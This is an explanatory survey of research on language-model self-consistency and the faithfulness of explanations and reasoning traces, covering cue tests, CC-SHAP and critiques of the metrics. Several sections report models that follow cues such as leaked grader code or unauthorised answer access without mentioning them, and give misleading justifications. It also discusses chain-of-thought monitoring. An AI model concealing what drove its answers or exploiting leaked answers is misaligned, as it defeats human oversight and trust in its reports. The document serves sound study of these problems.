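Judging whether two free-text outputs mean the same thing is hard, so Chen and colleagues used multiple choice. They took 400 passages from Wikipedia articles newer than the models' training data and 400 opening turns from everyday dialogues. The model had to pick its own continuation, one to six words long, from five options that also included the continuations of three other models and the real one. The three smaller GPT-3 models scored about 20%, the level expected by chance. The largest, davinci-003, scored 26% to 31% on Wikipedia and 30% to 37% on dialogue. In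 a separate comparison, GPT-4 reached 59.9% on dialogue with six-word options, but only 18% to 27% on Wikipedia.

Even the scores above chance may not reflect self-knowledge. The prompts included up to ten solved examples in which the model's own continuation was the right choice, so a model could learn to recognize a style from them. A low score also may not amount to self-contradiction. "What is the best film of 2022?" is about films, while "What would your response to that question be?" is about the model. A model that gets the prediction wrong has made a false statement about itself, not two incompatible statements about films. Chen and colleagues count it as inconsistent because they define the two prompts as equivalent.

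### Replacing a step with the model's own answer

*Compositional consistency* concerns a question that contains a smaller question. The researcher asks for 2 × 3, asks for 2 × 3 + 4, and then asks the longer question again with the model's own answer in place of 2 × 3. If p is "2 × 3" and p′ is "_ + 4", the definition has two conditions:

1. p ~ g(p), so the answer to the smaller question is right.
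2. g(f(p′, p)) ~ g(f(p′, g(p))), so the longer question gets the same answer before and after the replacement.

A model is consistent if it meets both conditions and inconsistent if it meets exactly one. If it meets neither, Chen and colleagues don't count the case as consistent or inconsistent.

| 2 × 3 | 2 × 3 + 4 | Own answer + 4 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 10 | Consistent |
| 6 | 11 | 11 | Consistent |
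| 6 | 11 | 10 | Inconsistent |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | Inconsistent |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | Neither |

The answers in the row 5, 9, 9 are coherent, since 2 × 3 + 4 would be 9 if 2 × 3 were 5. The definition still counts them as inconsistent because condition 1 requires a true answer to the smaller question. The answers in the row 5, 10, 9 contradict each other, since the two longer sums must be equal if 2 × 3 is 5. The definition does not count them as inconsistent, because 2 × 3 + 4 and 5 + 4 actually have different values, so a model need not give them the same answer. A test of coherence alone would drop condition 1 and classify both rows the opposite way.

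Chen and colleagues applied this definition directly in their experiments. For arithmetic, they generated 400 nested expressions with numbers up to 999, and counted a case as consistent only if the model got the smaller expression right and gave matching answers to the longer ones. They also had models translate 400 questions about American geography into a database query language. Here, they counted a case as consistent if the model translated a phrase correctly (such as "city with the most population") and its translation of the whole question contained that piece. No model reached 50% consistency on the arithmetic or 65% on the geography questions.

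Condition 1 had little effect on the arithmetic result. In 90% of the inconsistent cases, the answer to the smaller expression was right and the answers to the longer expressions differed, so coherent mistakes like 5, 9, 9 made up only about a tenth. For the geography questions, a wrong translation of the smaller phrase accounted for about 41% of the inconsistent cases, so a good part of that measure reflects accuracy. This overlap also helps explain why more accurate models were more consistent in the arithmetic test.

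### Newer models

Chen and colleagues ran their experiments in 2022 and 2023, on models that answered without long reasoning. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) tested much newer models in April 2026. They wrote 350 logic questions and four rewrites of each. In one original, the ground is wet whenever it rains, it is raining now, and the question is whether the ground is wet. One rewrite replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." Others change the question to whether the ground is not wet, or whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.

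| Model | Original right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

If the rewrites were no harder than the originals and errors were independent, 98.9% accuracy would give about 95% in the last column. GPT-5.4-mini scored far below that, mainly because of contrapositives and double negations. It handled changes to the passive voice well, so rewording alone does not explain the low score.

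Gu and Chen call the last column "family consistency", although, like the measure in Chen and colleagues' experiments, it requires correct answers. A model that gave consistent but wrong answers to all five versions of a question would fail, though this rarely happened. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning is the model most likely to have done so, since it wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to many questions about "all" and "some", but the counts for each type of rewrite imply that it gave that answer to all five versions of a question at most five times. When a model gets the original right and a rewrite wrong, its answers conflict, so the gap between the two columns is the share of questions on which the model definitely contradicted itself. This share is 38.6% for GPT-5.4-mini and 1.7% for o4-mini.

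More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's family score on nested negations from 50% to 94% but lowered it on "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%, which left the total unchanged.

Some of the negation failures may come from how a model reads the question. In English, "Is it not correct that...?" invites a "yes". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses "Is it false that...?" to keep the pair neutral, because the other wording might push a model to agree with the questioner.

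Models can also answer ordinary paraphrases inconsistently. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models, with GPT-4.1 among the strongest. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points, but changes on individual questions were larger and partly cancelled out. In the worst case, the answer to the original wording and the majority answer across versions differed in correctness on 23% of questions. For up to 47% of questions, results differed among the versions.

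For factual questions, Faghih and colleagues compared grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted), not the answers themselves. Two different wrong dates therefore count as agreement even though they contradict each other, while a right answer and a refusal to guess count as disagreement even though they don't. This makes the 47% a better measure of unreliability than of how often answers contradict each other.

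In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that models trained only to predict the next token did poorly on negation, mutual exclusion and paraphrase. They also found that larger models satisfied some of the constraints less often than smaller ones.

### Random variation and stable contradiction

Two answers can differ because the questions differ or because the model sampled different tokens. Suppose a model answers "yes" 70% of the time to a question and 70% of the time to its paraphrase. The wording has no effect, but a sampled answer to one will disagree with a sampled answer to the other 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. Two sampled answers to the original question disagree just as often. By contrast, a model that answers "yes" 95% of the time to both a statement and its negation contradicts itself in about 90% of sample pairs,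 and taking a majority vote on each makes the contradiction almost certain as the number of samples grows.

Recent models still sometimes give conflicting answers to the same prompt. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports ten runs of each of 270 prompts. The answers mostly supported each other on 97.0% of prompts for GPT 5.5 and 92.2% for Claude 4.7. According to one of Claude's answers, the web protocol HTTPS guarantees both encryption and validation of the domain, but according to another answer to the same prompt, it guarantees only encryption. A researcher who had sampled one answer to each of two wordings of the question could easily have attributed such a conflict to the wording.

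Elazar, Chen, Faghih and their colleagues took the model's most likely output instead of sampling at random. This removes the noise, apart from small hardware effects, but exaggerates small changes when two answers are almost equally likely. If a paraphrase moves the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49%, the answer flips and the pair counts as a full contradiction, even though the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

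Comparing whole distributions of answers avoids both problems. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) sampled 30 answers to a question as written and 30 with an irrelevant sentence in front, such as "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. Their score is 1 minus the distance between the two answer distributions, so a model that splits 70 to 30 in both conditions scores as stable. Across 16 models, this stability predicted correct answers somewhat better than vote agreement did. On simple arithmetic problems, the AUROC was 0.92 for stability and 0.86 for vote agreement. But on high-school statistics, the figures were only 0.60 and 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

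Liu and colleagues found that models with fewer cycles in their preferences also gave more consistent answers across repeated samples. Some apparent failures of logic may therefore come from answers that vary between samples. Asking for a reasoning trace often produced more cycles, possibly because the standards used in the traces varied from pair to pair.

### From contradiction to error

As with the train journey, contradictory answers cannot all be true, so at least one must be wrong, even if we have no answer key. Contradictions therefore also set a minimum error rate. If a share c of question pairs get contradictory answers, each of those pairs contains at least one wrong answer, so at least c/2 of all the answers are wrong. With contradictions on 30% of pairs, at least 15% of the answers are wrong. When questions come in groups of three, as in the sparrow example, and a share c of the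 groups get contradictory answers, the minimum is c/3.

The argument depends on the questions having definite answers and on the rule between them being true. "Birds have feet" is a safe rule, but "birds can fly" has exceptions, and a model that accepts it and denies that penguins fly has made no mistake. Ambiguous questions also weaken the argument. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, gave models number sequences that fit more than one rule. The sequence 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 under the rule 4x + 3, and with 15 under a rule that combines 3x and 3 bit by bit. They asked for the next number and for the rule in separate conversations. A model that answers "19" and then gives the bitwise rule has given two answers that are each defensible but inconsistent with each other.

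GPT-4's two answers were consistent with each other 82% of the time and text-davinci-003's 67%, compared with 15% and 9% for random choices at the same levels of accuracy. Text-davinci-003 almost always gave the other valid continuation more probability than any invalid one. When its answers were consistent, it preferred one continuation but still gave weight to others, which a test that records only the top answer cannot detect.

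Even when a contradiction proves an error, correcting it takes more information. Kassner and colleagues used a program that flips a model's answers to reduce the total weight of broken rules. This usually helped, raising accuracy (measured by F1, which balances missed truths against accepted falsehoods) from 69% to 86%. But when the model, Macaw, had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, the program reversed the answer because the false one fitted better with Macaw's answers that rats catch mice and have tails.

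A model's answers can be consistent and still be false. There are 2ⁿ ways to judge n unrelated statements and their negations true or false without contradiction, or 1,024 for ten statements, and only one of them is entirely correct. In some settings, more consistent models also make more errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. The models whose judgements best matched their own output also repeated more of a set of physician-confirmed clinical mistakes. Ten models are too few to establish why, but one possible explanation is that a model applies the same wrong idea when it writes and when it checks.

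The evidence about faithfulness is even weaker, because these tests score only the answers. A model that has memorised that 2 × 3 is 6 and that 2 × 3 + 4 is 10 would pass the test of compositional consistency even if it also wrote out an addition that played no part in producing the 10. A contradiction does not prove that a trace is unfaithful either, since one trace may accurately record a mistake in adding 6 and 4 while another accurately records the correct sum. Researchers who use contradictory pairs as evidence about traces therefore also have to compare the reasons stated in the traces.

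## Checking an explanation against the model's behaviour

In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) compared a model's explanations as well as its answers. Their model takes a premise and a hypothesis, predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, and generates a one-sentence explanation. Given a premise describing a man snowboarding in midair, the model predicted that it entails "A guy is outside in the snow", because "Snowboarding is done outside." It also predicted that the same premise contradicts "The guy is outside", because "Snowboarding is not done outside."

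Camburu and colleagues found such pairs with an automatic search:

1. Train a second network to work backwards, from a premise and an explanation to a hypothesis that could have led to that explanation.
2. Take an explanation from the original model and write statements that contradict it, by deleting "not" or by borrowing the wording typical of a different verdict.
3. Use the second network to turn each of these statements into a new hypothesis.
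4. Give the new hypothesis to the original model, and count a success only if its explanation matches one of the contradictory statements word for word.

Starting from 9,824 test examples, the search found 1,044 contradictory pairs, of which 540 were distinct. In a sample, about 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic. At that rate, roughly 443 of the distinct pairs are realistic, or one for every 22 test examples. Three earlier attempts to find contradictions by hand had found none.

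If two explanations contradict each other, at least one misdescribes how the model decided, or the model decided badly at least once. The contradiction alone is not enough to tell which, because a faithful explanation can describe a bad decision. The snowboarding model is close to an example of this, because it computes its verdict from the explanation alone. Its explanation, "Snowboarding is not done outside", is false, but the model used it to reach the verdict of contradiction.

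### Inserted words and rebuilt inputs

A single explanation is easier to test if the researcher already knows something that influenced the answer. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted words into an input until the model's answer changed. The explanation of the new answer passes if it contains at least one of the inserted words. In one failure, changing "a tall person in a suit" to "a tall person in a blue suit" changed the answer from neutral to contradiction, but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention "blue".

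The models were versions of T5-base, a small Google model, trained in four ways to produce both answers and explanations. For each input, Atanasova and colleagues tried up to 16 random adjectives and adverbs and up to 16 insertions from an editing model. The ranges below cover the four training methods.

| Task | Answer changed | Inserted words missing, as share of changed answers | Inserted words missing, as share of all inputs |
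|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| Common-sense questions | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| Spotting the absurd sentence | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

The results in the last column partly depend on how many insertions the researchers tried, since trying more would change more answers. A correct explanation can also fail the test, because an inserted word may shift the model's focus to another part of the input, which the explanation then names. Atanasova and colleagues expected this to be rare but did not test it. The test is also easy to pass, since an explanation that repeated the whole input would always contain the inserted words.

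Their other test checks whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the answer. They build a new input from the explanation, which passes if the model gives the same answer as before. In one example, the model labelled a premise and hypothesis neutral and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The new premise was "People are talking" and the new hypothesis was "They are having a chat". The model labelled the new pair entailment, so the explanation failed.

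For premises and hypotheses, the rebuilding worked only when the explanation followed a known template, which was the case for 39% to 45% of inputs. Failures made up 7.7% to 9.7% of all inputs in the results table, but up to 14% in the accompanying text. For the absurd sentences, where rebuilding always worked, 23% to 40% failed. No training method was consistently best across the tests.

### "Self-consistency checks"

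Madsen and colleagues had the model itself alter the input, or say which words to remove. They tested three kinds of explanation:

- For a *counterfactual* explanation, the model edits the input so that it would give the opposite answer. The explanation passes if the model then does so.
- For an *attribution*, the model lists the words it needs, and the researchers blank them out. The explanation passes if the model can no longer answer.
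- For a *redaction*, the model blanks out the words itself, with the same criterion.

In one case, Llama 2 70B rejected a biology graduate for a senior software job. When asked for a small edit to the CV that would reverse its decision, it changed the degree to computer science, and in a new session it accepted the edited CV. The new session matters because the model might just comply with the request for an opposite answer if that request were still in its context.

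Madsen and colleagues ran these checks on Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The tasks used film reviews, two sets of questions about short stories, and pairs of texts where one may entail the other. They scored only inputs that the model had classified correctly. The results depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. Llama 2 70B's counterfactuals passed only on film reviews, while its attributions passed only on the entailment task and the simpler story questions. On film reviews, the explanations that did best were counterfactuals for Llama 2, attributions for Mistral and redactions for Falcon 40B. Changing the wording of the prompts made little difference for Llama 2 70B, the only model they tested this on.

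"Self-consistency check" is a good name for the procedure, but Madsen and colleagues also call an explanation that passes "faithful", which is a stronger claim. A model that rewrites a positive film review as a negative one will usually pass the counterfactual check, since almost any reader would classify the new review as negative. But the edit may not show which words determined the original classification. A model that blanked out the entire review would pass too, though Madsen and colleagues did not see models do this. They argue that a model might pass by imitating people well both when it classifies and when it explains, without any access to its own workings. They accept such explanations as faithful, which seems too generous under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness.

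Other tests can give different results from this one. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) ranked models' explanations using Madsen and colleagues' check and another faithfulness metric. They found that the choice of metric affected which explanations ranked highest.

### Cues that the trace leaves out

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of test to reasoning traces in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions from 13 difficult reasoning tasks, with and without a cue. One cue was an answer suggested by the user, and another was a set of worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). A trace fails the test if the cue changes the answer and the trace does not mention the cue. Cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 points, and the traces rarely mentioned them.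 Many instead gave a detailed argument for the wrong answer.

They also ran an experiment on social stereotypes that needed no such cue. A typical question describes two people, gives a weak piece of evidence about each, and asks which one did something disreputable. A paired version swaps the evidence. A model that picks one person because of the evidence should pick the other after the swap, so it fails if it picks the same person both times and cites the evidence each time. Random variation could cause some of these failures, but then only about half would match the stereotype. More than half did, and the traces did not give the stereotype as a reason.

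Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, applied the cue test to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, with six cues:

- a user's opinion
- an earlier answer attributed to the model
- a black square beside the favoured option
- an answer key in the question's metadata
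- leaked code from the program that grades the answers
- a message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer

When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in its trace 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The traces that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Both rates are low, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models do.

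### Replications and the choice of judge

Later replications found higher rates of acknowledgement on open models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with versions of the same six cues, each pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a cue in the text moved the model to that answer. A second model, used as a judge, read these traces and classed 69.7% as acknowledging the cue. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relation to model size. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure.

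Young's cues were more explicit than the originals, which may account for part of the difference. The method of judging also affects the results. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 traces in different ways. One method was to search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and, if there were none, to have three models vote. The other was to ask Claude Sonnet 4 whether the trace depended on the cue to reach its answer.

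| Cue | Passed by phrase search and vote | Passed by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer key in the metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What the grading system expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 82.6% | 69.7% |

For the expert's opinion, 883 traces passed the phrase search and vote but failed under Sonnet, and only 2 did the reverse. Most of the 883 evidently mention the expert without presenting the opinion as a reason for the answer. The method also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B comes first under the phrase search and vote but seventh under Sonnet.

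*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested 30 models with the original wording of the cues but could not reproduce the DeepSeek-R1 figures. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, R1's traces scored far higher than Chen, Benton and colleagues had reported, whereas the older Claude 3 Opus gave the same traces a score close to the published 39%. The published score may therefore depend as much on the judge as on R1.

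In one trace, R1 works through a question of contract law, reaches option B, and adds that the metadata gives the same answer. Of the two judges, Claude 3 Opus counted this as relying on the metadata, while Opus 4.8 decided that the legal analysis would have led to B anyway. Opus 4.8 seems right about the text, but R1 had chosen a different option when it saw no metadata, so the legal analysis may not have been as independent as it looks.

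Anthropic had written in documents accompanying several Claude models that recent models follow such cues too rarely for the test to be useful. All 30 models in the Redwood replication still followed them, though the newer Claude models did so less than the older ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow a wrong cue and rarely mentioned it. For the GPT models and the newest Claude models, the judge saw only a summary of the trace, which may have left out a mention of the cue.

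To pass in this replication, a trace had to both mention the cue and rely on it. Traces passed more often when the cue was wrong than when it was correct, by a median of 34 points across models, or about 21 points counting mentions alone. When the cue is correct, a model may reach the same answer by itself on a second attempt, in which case the cue has no influence to report. Leaving out questions that a model ever answered correctly without the cue reduced the 34-point gap to 19 points.

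People who see only a model's final response learn much less about cues. In *Lie to Me*, a rough keyword search found the cue in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but a short final response leaves out most of the trace anyway.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a trace unfaithful merely for omitting a cue. A model computes through many components in parallel, while a trace is a single sequence of text, so every trace must omit something. In their view, a trace that omits a cue may be incomplete but still accurately reflect the model's reasoning in the steps it contains. A trace can also pass the test by mentioning a cue that had no effect on the decision. They conclude that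 the test measures whether models report a known influence, which is useful to know but is not the same as faithfulness.

They first reproduced the usual result. At least 80% of the traces failed across three small Llama and Gemma models, three sets of questions and three cues (a professor's opinion, metadata and black squares). They then offered three kinds of evidence that many of these traces are better than they look.

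Their first argument uses tests that alter the trace or the model's memory of its steps. In some settings, more than half of the failing traces affected the answer.

Next, they drew 128 samples per question and checked how often at least one of several traces mentioned the cue. If n samples follow the cue and m of them mention it, the chance that a random set of k includes a mention is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

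With the professor's opinion as the cue, this reached almost 0.9 at k = 16 for Gemma but stayed below 0.5 for the two small Llama models. It hardly rose for the other two cues. Zaman and Srivastava argue that more samples would not help if the traces were truly unfaithful, so they take the steady rise under the professor cue as evidence of incompleteness.

This argument is weak because the measure can never fall as k grows, and it rises whenever some samples mention the cue, whatever the reason. If a model mentions the cue at random in 13% of its traces, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentions it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, yet someone who reads a single trace would still see no mention 87% of the time. If the model almost never mentions the cue, the curve stays nearly flat. Different rates of mention for different cues would thus produce both patterns.

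The judge was also unreliable. According to human labels, only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the cue did so, and it found only 31% of the traces that did. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tampering tests on traces with no cue words and reached the same conclusions. This does not fix the problem with faithful@k, which counts a success even if the only mention among 16 samples is one the judge marked wrongly.

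Their third argument is stronger. It separates the effect that a cue has through the trace from the effect it has directly. Write x for the question and x′ for the question with the cue, t for the trace written without the cue and t′ for the trace written with it, and p for the probability of the answer that the cue favours. Then, averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(x′, t) − p(x, t)

indirect effect = p(x, t′) − p(x, t)

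Suppose the favoured answer has a probability of 10% with neither the cue nor its trace. If adding only the cue raises this to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If adding only the trace raises it to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points. Zaman and Srivastava used traces that did not mention the cue. When the cue was the professor's opinion, they found an indirect effect above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so these traces influenced the answer and did not merely justify one the model had already reached.

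A trace can still mislead even when it carries a cue's influence. In the train example, the user's opinion could have led the model to count 35 minutes as 25, and that mistake could have led to the answer "no". The trace would then be accurate about the last step but wouldn't show why the calculation went wrong. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests two reasons a model might not mention a cue. Human feedback during training may penalise it for admitting to stereotypes or dubious shortcuts, and training for correct answers may do little to encourage mentioning the cue.

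Researchers still classify such results differently. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats a learned but unmentioned cue as a failure of completeness, while *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists Turpin and colleagues' findings under fabrication and keeps omission as a separate category. The classification should probably depend on what the trace states. "I worked this out without using the metadata" is false if the metadata changed the answer. A trace that shows only the calculation contains no such statement, but readers will naturally assume that the answer would have been the same without the cue. Either trace would lead someone to make the same mistake when predicting what the model will do next.

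How much an omission matters also depends on how much reasoning the model must write out to use the cue. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation group METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B maths problems that the models could not solve, along with cues to the answers. Some cues stated the answer, as in the earlier experiments. Others took several steps to decipher, such as an email saying that the answer is 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser. Because the models often ignored the cues, METR used a prompt designed to make them rely on the cues.

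Among 21,272 traces with cues that the models could not decipher without writing out steps, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the cue. This criterion is looser than the one Chen, Benton and colleagues used. A trace that works out 7 + 8 × 2 correctly meets it even if the model writes that the sum came to it in a dream. When METR required the trace to acknowledge the cue, models often failed to do so, even with difficult cues. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports a similar pattern in 11 models, which followed simple cues without saying so but did this at little more than the baseline rate when the cues required calculation.

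METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the problems and traces, without the cues, and judge whether the model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the traces that used a cue and 96.2% of those that did not. A trace that fails the cue test can therefore still contain signs of a problem, such as an answer that its steps do not support.

If the researcher has ruled out chance, a failed cue test shows that the explanation omits or misstates an influence on the answer. The steps in the explanation may still have influenced the answer too.

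### How much a pass is worth

A pass means that the researcher found no mismatch on the inputs tried. If 100 altered inputs produce no mismatch, the true rate for inputs of that kind could still be 3%, since a rate that high would go unnoticed about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That limit does not apply to other kinds of input. In Young's data, Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grading system's expected answer in 96.4% of the cases where that cue changed its answer, but acknowledged an expert's opinion in only 24.2% of such cases. Someone who had tested only the grading cue would have badly misjudged how the model handles opinions. This mistake could be easier to make with a model trained on particular cues.

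Mentioning an influence also doesn't prove that it was strong. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) checked whether each of 30 traces acknowledged an authority's opinion, then compared the results with a measure of the opinion's effect taken from the model's internal activations. The correlation was almost zero (0.006), but the sample was too small and too selective to rule out a link. Most of the other tests above use only inputs and outputs, and critics argue that such tests cannot establish faithfulness because they don't examine the model's internals.

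## The argument that faithfulness tests measure only consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank made this criticism in detail in a paper that appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in conference proceedings in 2024. They argue that researchers who set out to test faithfulness have been testing something weaker, and they include their own metric in that verdict. Their argument has five steps:

1. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. (This is Jacovi and Goldberg's definition.)
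2. That process takes place inside the model, in its weights and the computations that use them.
3. Existing tests alter a model's input or its trace and compare the outputs.
4. Different internal processes can produce the same outputs.
5. The tests therefore measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

Parcalabescu and Frank support step 4 by pointing out that a model trained to imitate human answers and human explanations might use different parameters for each and still give explanations that fit its answers. They compare testing a model to a police interrogation. A suspect who keeps a story straight for hours may be telling the truth, or the officer may not yet have found the question that exposes a contradiction. They would prefer something like a lie detector, which picks up signs that a suspect can't easily suppress.

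### From outputs to processes

The first four steps are hard to dispute, but they do not establish that the tests measure only consistency. People often measure one thing by observing another. We can read temperature from the length of a column of liquid in a thermometer because scientists have worked out how the two are related. Inputs and outputs can likewise reveal facts about a process. A failed cue test can show that a trace omits or misstates an influence on the answer, without anyone looking inside the model.

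The faithfulness tests have not been calibrated. To calibrate one, a researcher would need explanations already known to be faithful and others known to be unfaithful, and would check whether the test separates them. Parcalabescu and Frank note that no such ground truth exists, because people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. This better supports a weaker conclusion than theirs, that nobody had shown that passing a test indicates faithfulness. One of the tests may still measure it.

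### Is consistency necessary?

Parcalabescu and Frank also remark that a model could use shared parameters while giving contradictory answers. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that consistency is necessary for faithfulness. If the same internal process produces both an answer and its explanation, the explanation may well be faithful, and by their account a model could do this on two occasions and still contradict itself. The snowboarding model of Camburu and colleagues came close to this case, since it computed each verdict from its explanation, and its explanations still conflicted. Faithful explanations therefore need not be consistent with each other.

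Consistency between an explanation and the model's later behaviour is more plausibly necessary for faithfulness, but it isn't always necessary either. Suppose a model rejects a loan application because the applicant's income is too low, and gives that reason. A researcher raises the income, and the model rejects the application again, this time because of a missed payment that played no part in the first decision. The first explanation was faithful even though changing the income did not change the answer. If the model had written that income was the only obstacle, the second rejection would have shown that the explanation was false. A mismatch counts against an explanation only to the extent that the explanation implies a particular answer to the altered input.

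### How CC-SHAP works

Parcalabescu and Frank's own metric, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input token contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation, without editing the input.

The contributions are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the N input tokens, and the winnings are the probability of a particular output token. Write val(S) for that probability when the model sees only the input tokens in the set S and the rest are masked. The contribution of token j is

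φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. This is the average gain from adding token j, taken over all the orders in which the tokens could arrive. (The formula in the paper omits a factor of 1/N, which makes no difference after the next step.)

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.2 with neither of two input tokens, 0.5 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 0.9 with both. The first token raises the probability by 0.3 if it is added before the second and by 0.6 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The second raises it by 0.1 or 0.4, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.7, the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9. An input of N tokens has 2ᴺ subsets, far too many to try, so Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the values from a random sample of about 2N subsets.

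The rest of the calculation has three steps:

1. Divide each contribution by the total size of all contributions, so that rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|. A token that lowers the output's probability keeps its minus sign.
2. If the output has several tokens, average these ratios over them. With T output tokens, cⱼ = (1/T) Σₜ rⱼᵗ, where rⱼᵗ is the ratio for output token t.
3. Take the cosine similarity between the averages for the answer, aⱼ, and those for the explanation, eⱼ:

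CC-SHAP = Σⱼ aⱼeⱼ / [√(Σⱼ aⱼ²) × √(Σⱼ eⱼ²)]

Suppose three input tokens contribute to a one-token answer in the ratios (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The explanation has two tokens, and the input tokens' contribution ratios are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) for the first and (0, 0.2, 0.8) for the second, which average to (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The numerator is 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.21. The denominator is √0.46 × √0.46 = 0.46, so CC-SHAP is 0.21/0.46, or about 0.46. A score of 1 means the input tokens contributed in the same proportions to both outputs. A negative score means that tokens that made the answer more likely tended to make the explanation less likely.

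CC-SHAP measures which input tokens matter but not what they are used for. "Snowboarding is done outside" and "Snowboarding is not done outside" could draw on the same input words in the same proportions and get the same score. A faithful explanation can also get a low score. The explanation "The second sentence made no difference" has to draw on the second sentence to mention it, even if the answer did not draw on it. This is a counterexample to Parcalabescu and Frank's claim that similar contributions are necessary for faithfulness.

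### Running the tests side by side

To compare the tests, Parcalabescu and Frank ran them on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 samples per task. They write of eight existing tests but list seven, to which they added CC-SHAP. The models, from the Llama 2, Mistral, Falcon and GPT-2 families, are now old. These are some of the pass rates on the task of judging whether a premise entails a hypothesis:

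| Test | Answer that passes | Llama 2 7B | Falcon 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words inserted in the input | Unchanged, or explanation mentions the words | 65% | 12% | 58% |
| Cue added to the prompt | Unchanged, or trace mentions the cue | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Trace cut short | Changed | 53% | 1% | 0% |
| Trace replaced with dots | Changed | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistake added to the trace | Changed | 58% | 5% | 0% |
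| Trace paraphrased | Unchanged | 47% | 99% | 100% |

Llama 2 7B's scores range from 1% to 65%, mostly because of the cue test, where it scores 1%. The other five scores lie between 47% and 65%, and with 100 samples, each has a margin of error of about 10 points.

GPT-2 scored 0% or 100% on every test except word insertion. It gave the same answer whatever happened to the trace, so it passed only the tests that require the answer to stay the same. It was also right only 37% of the time on a task where guessing gives 33%, so there was probably little reasoning for an explanation to describe.

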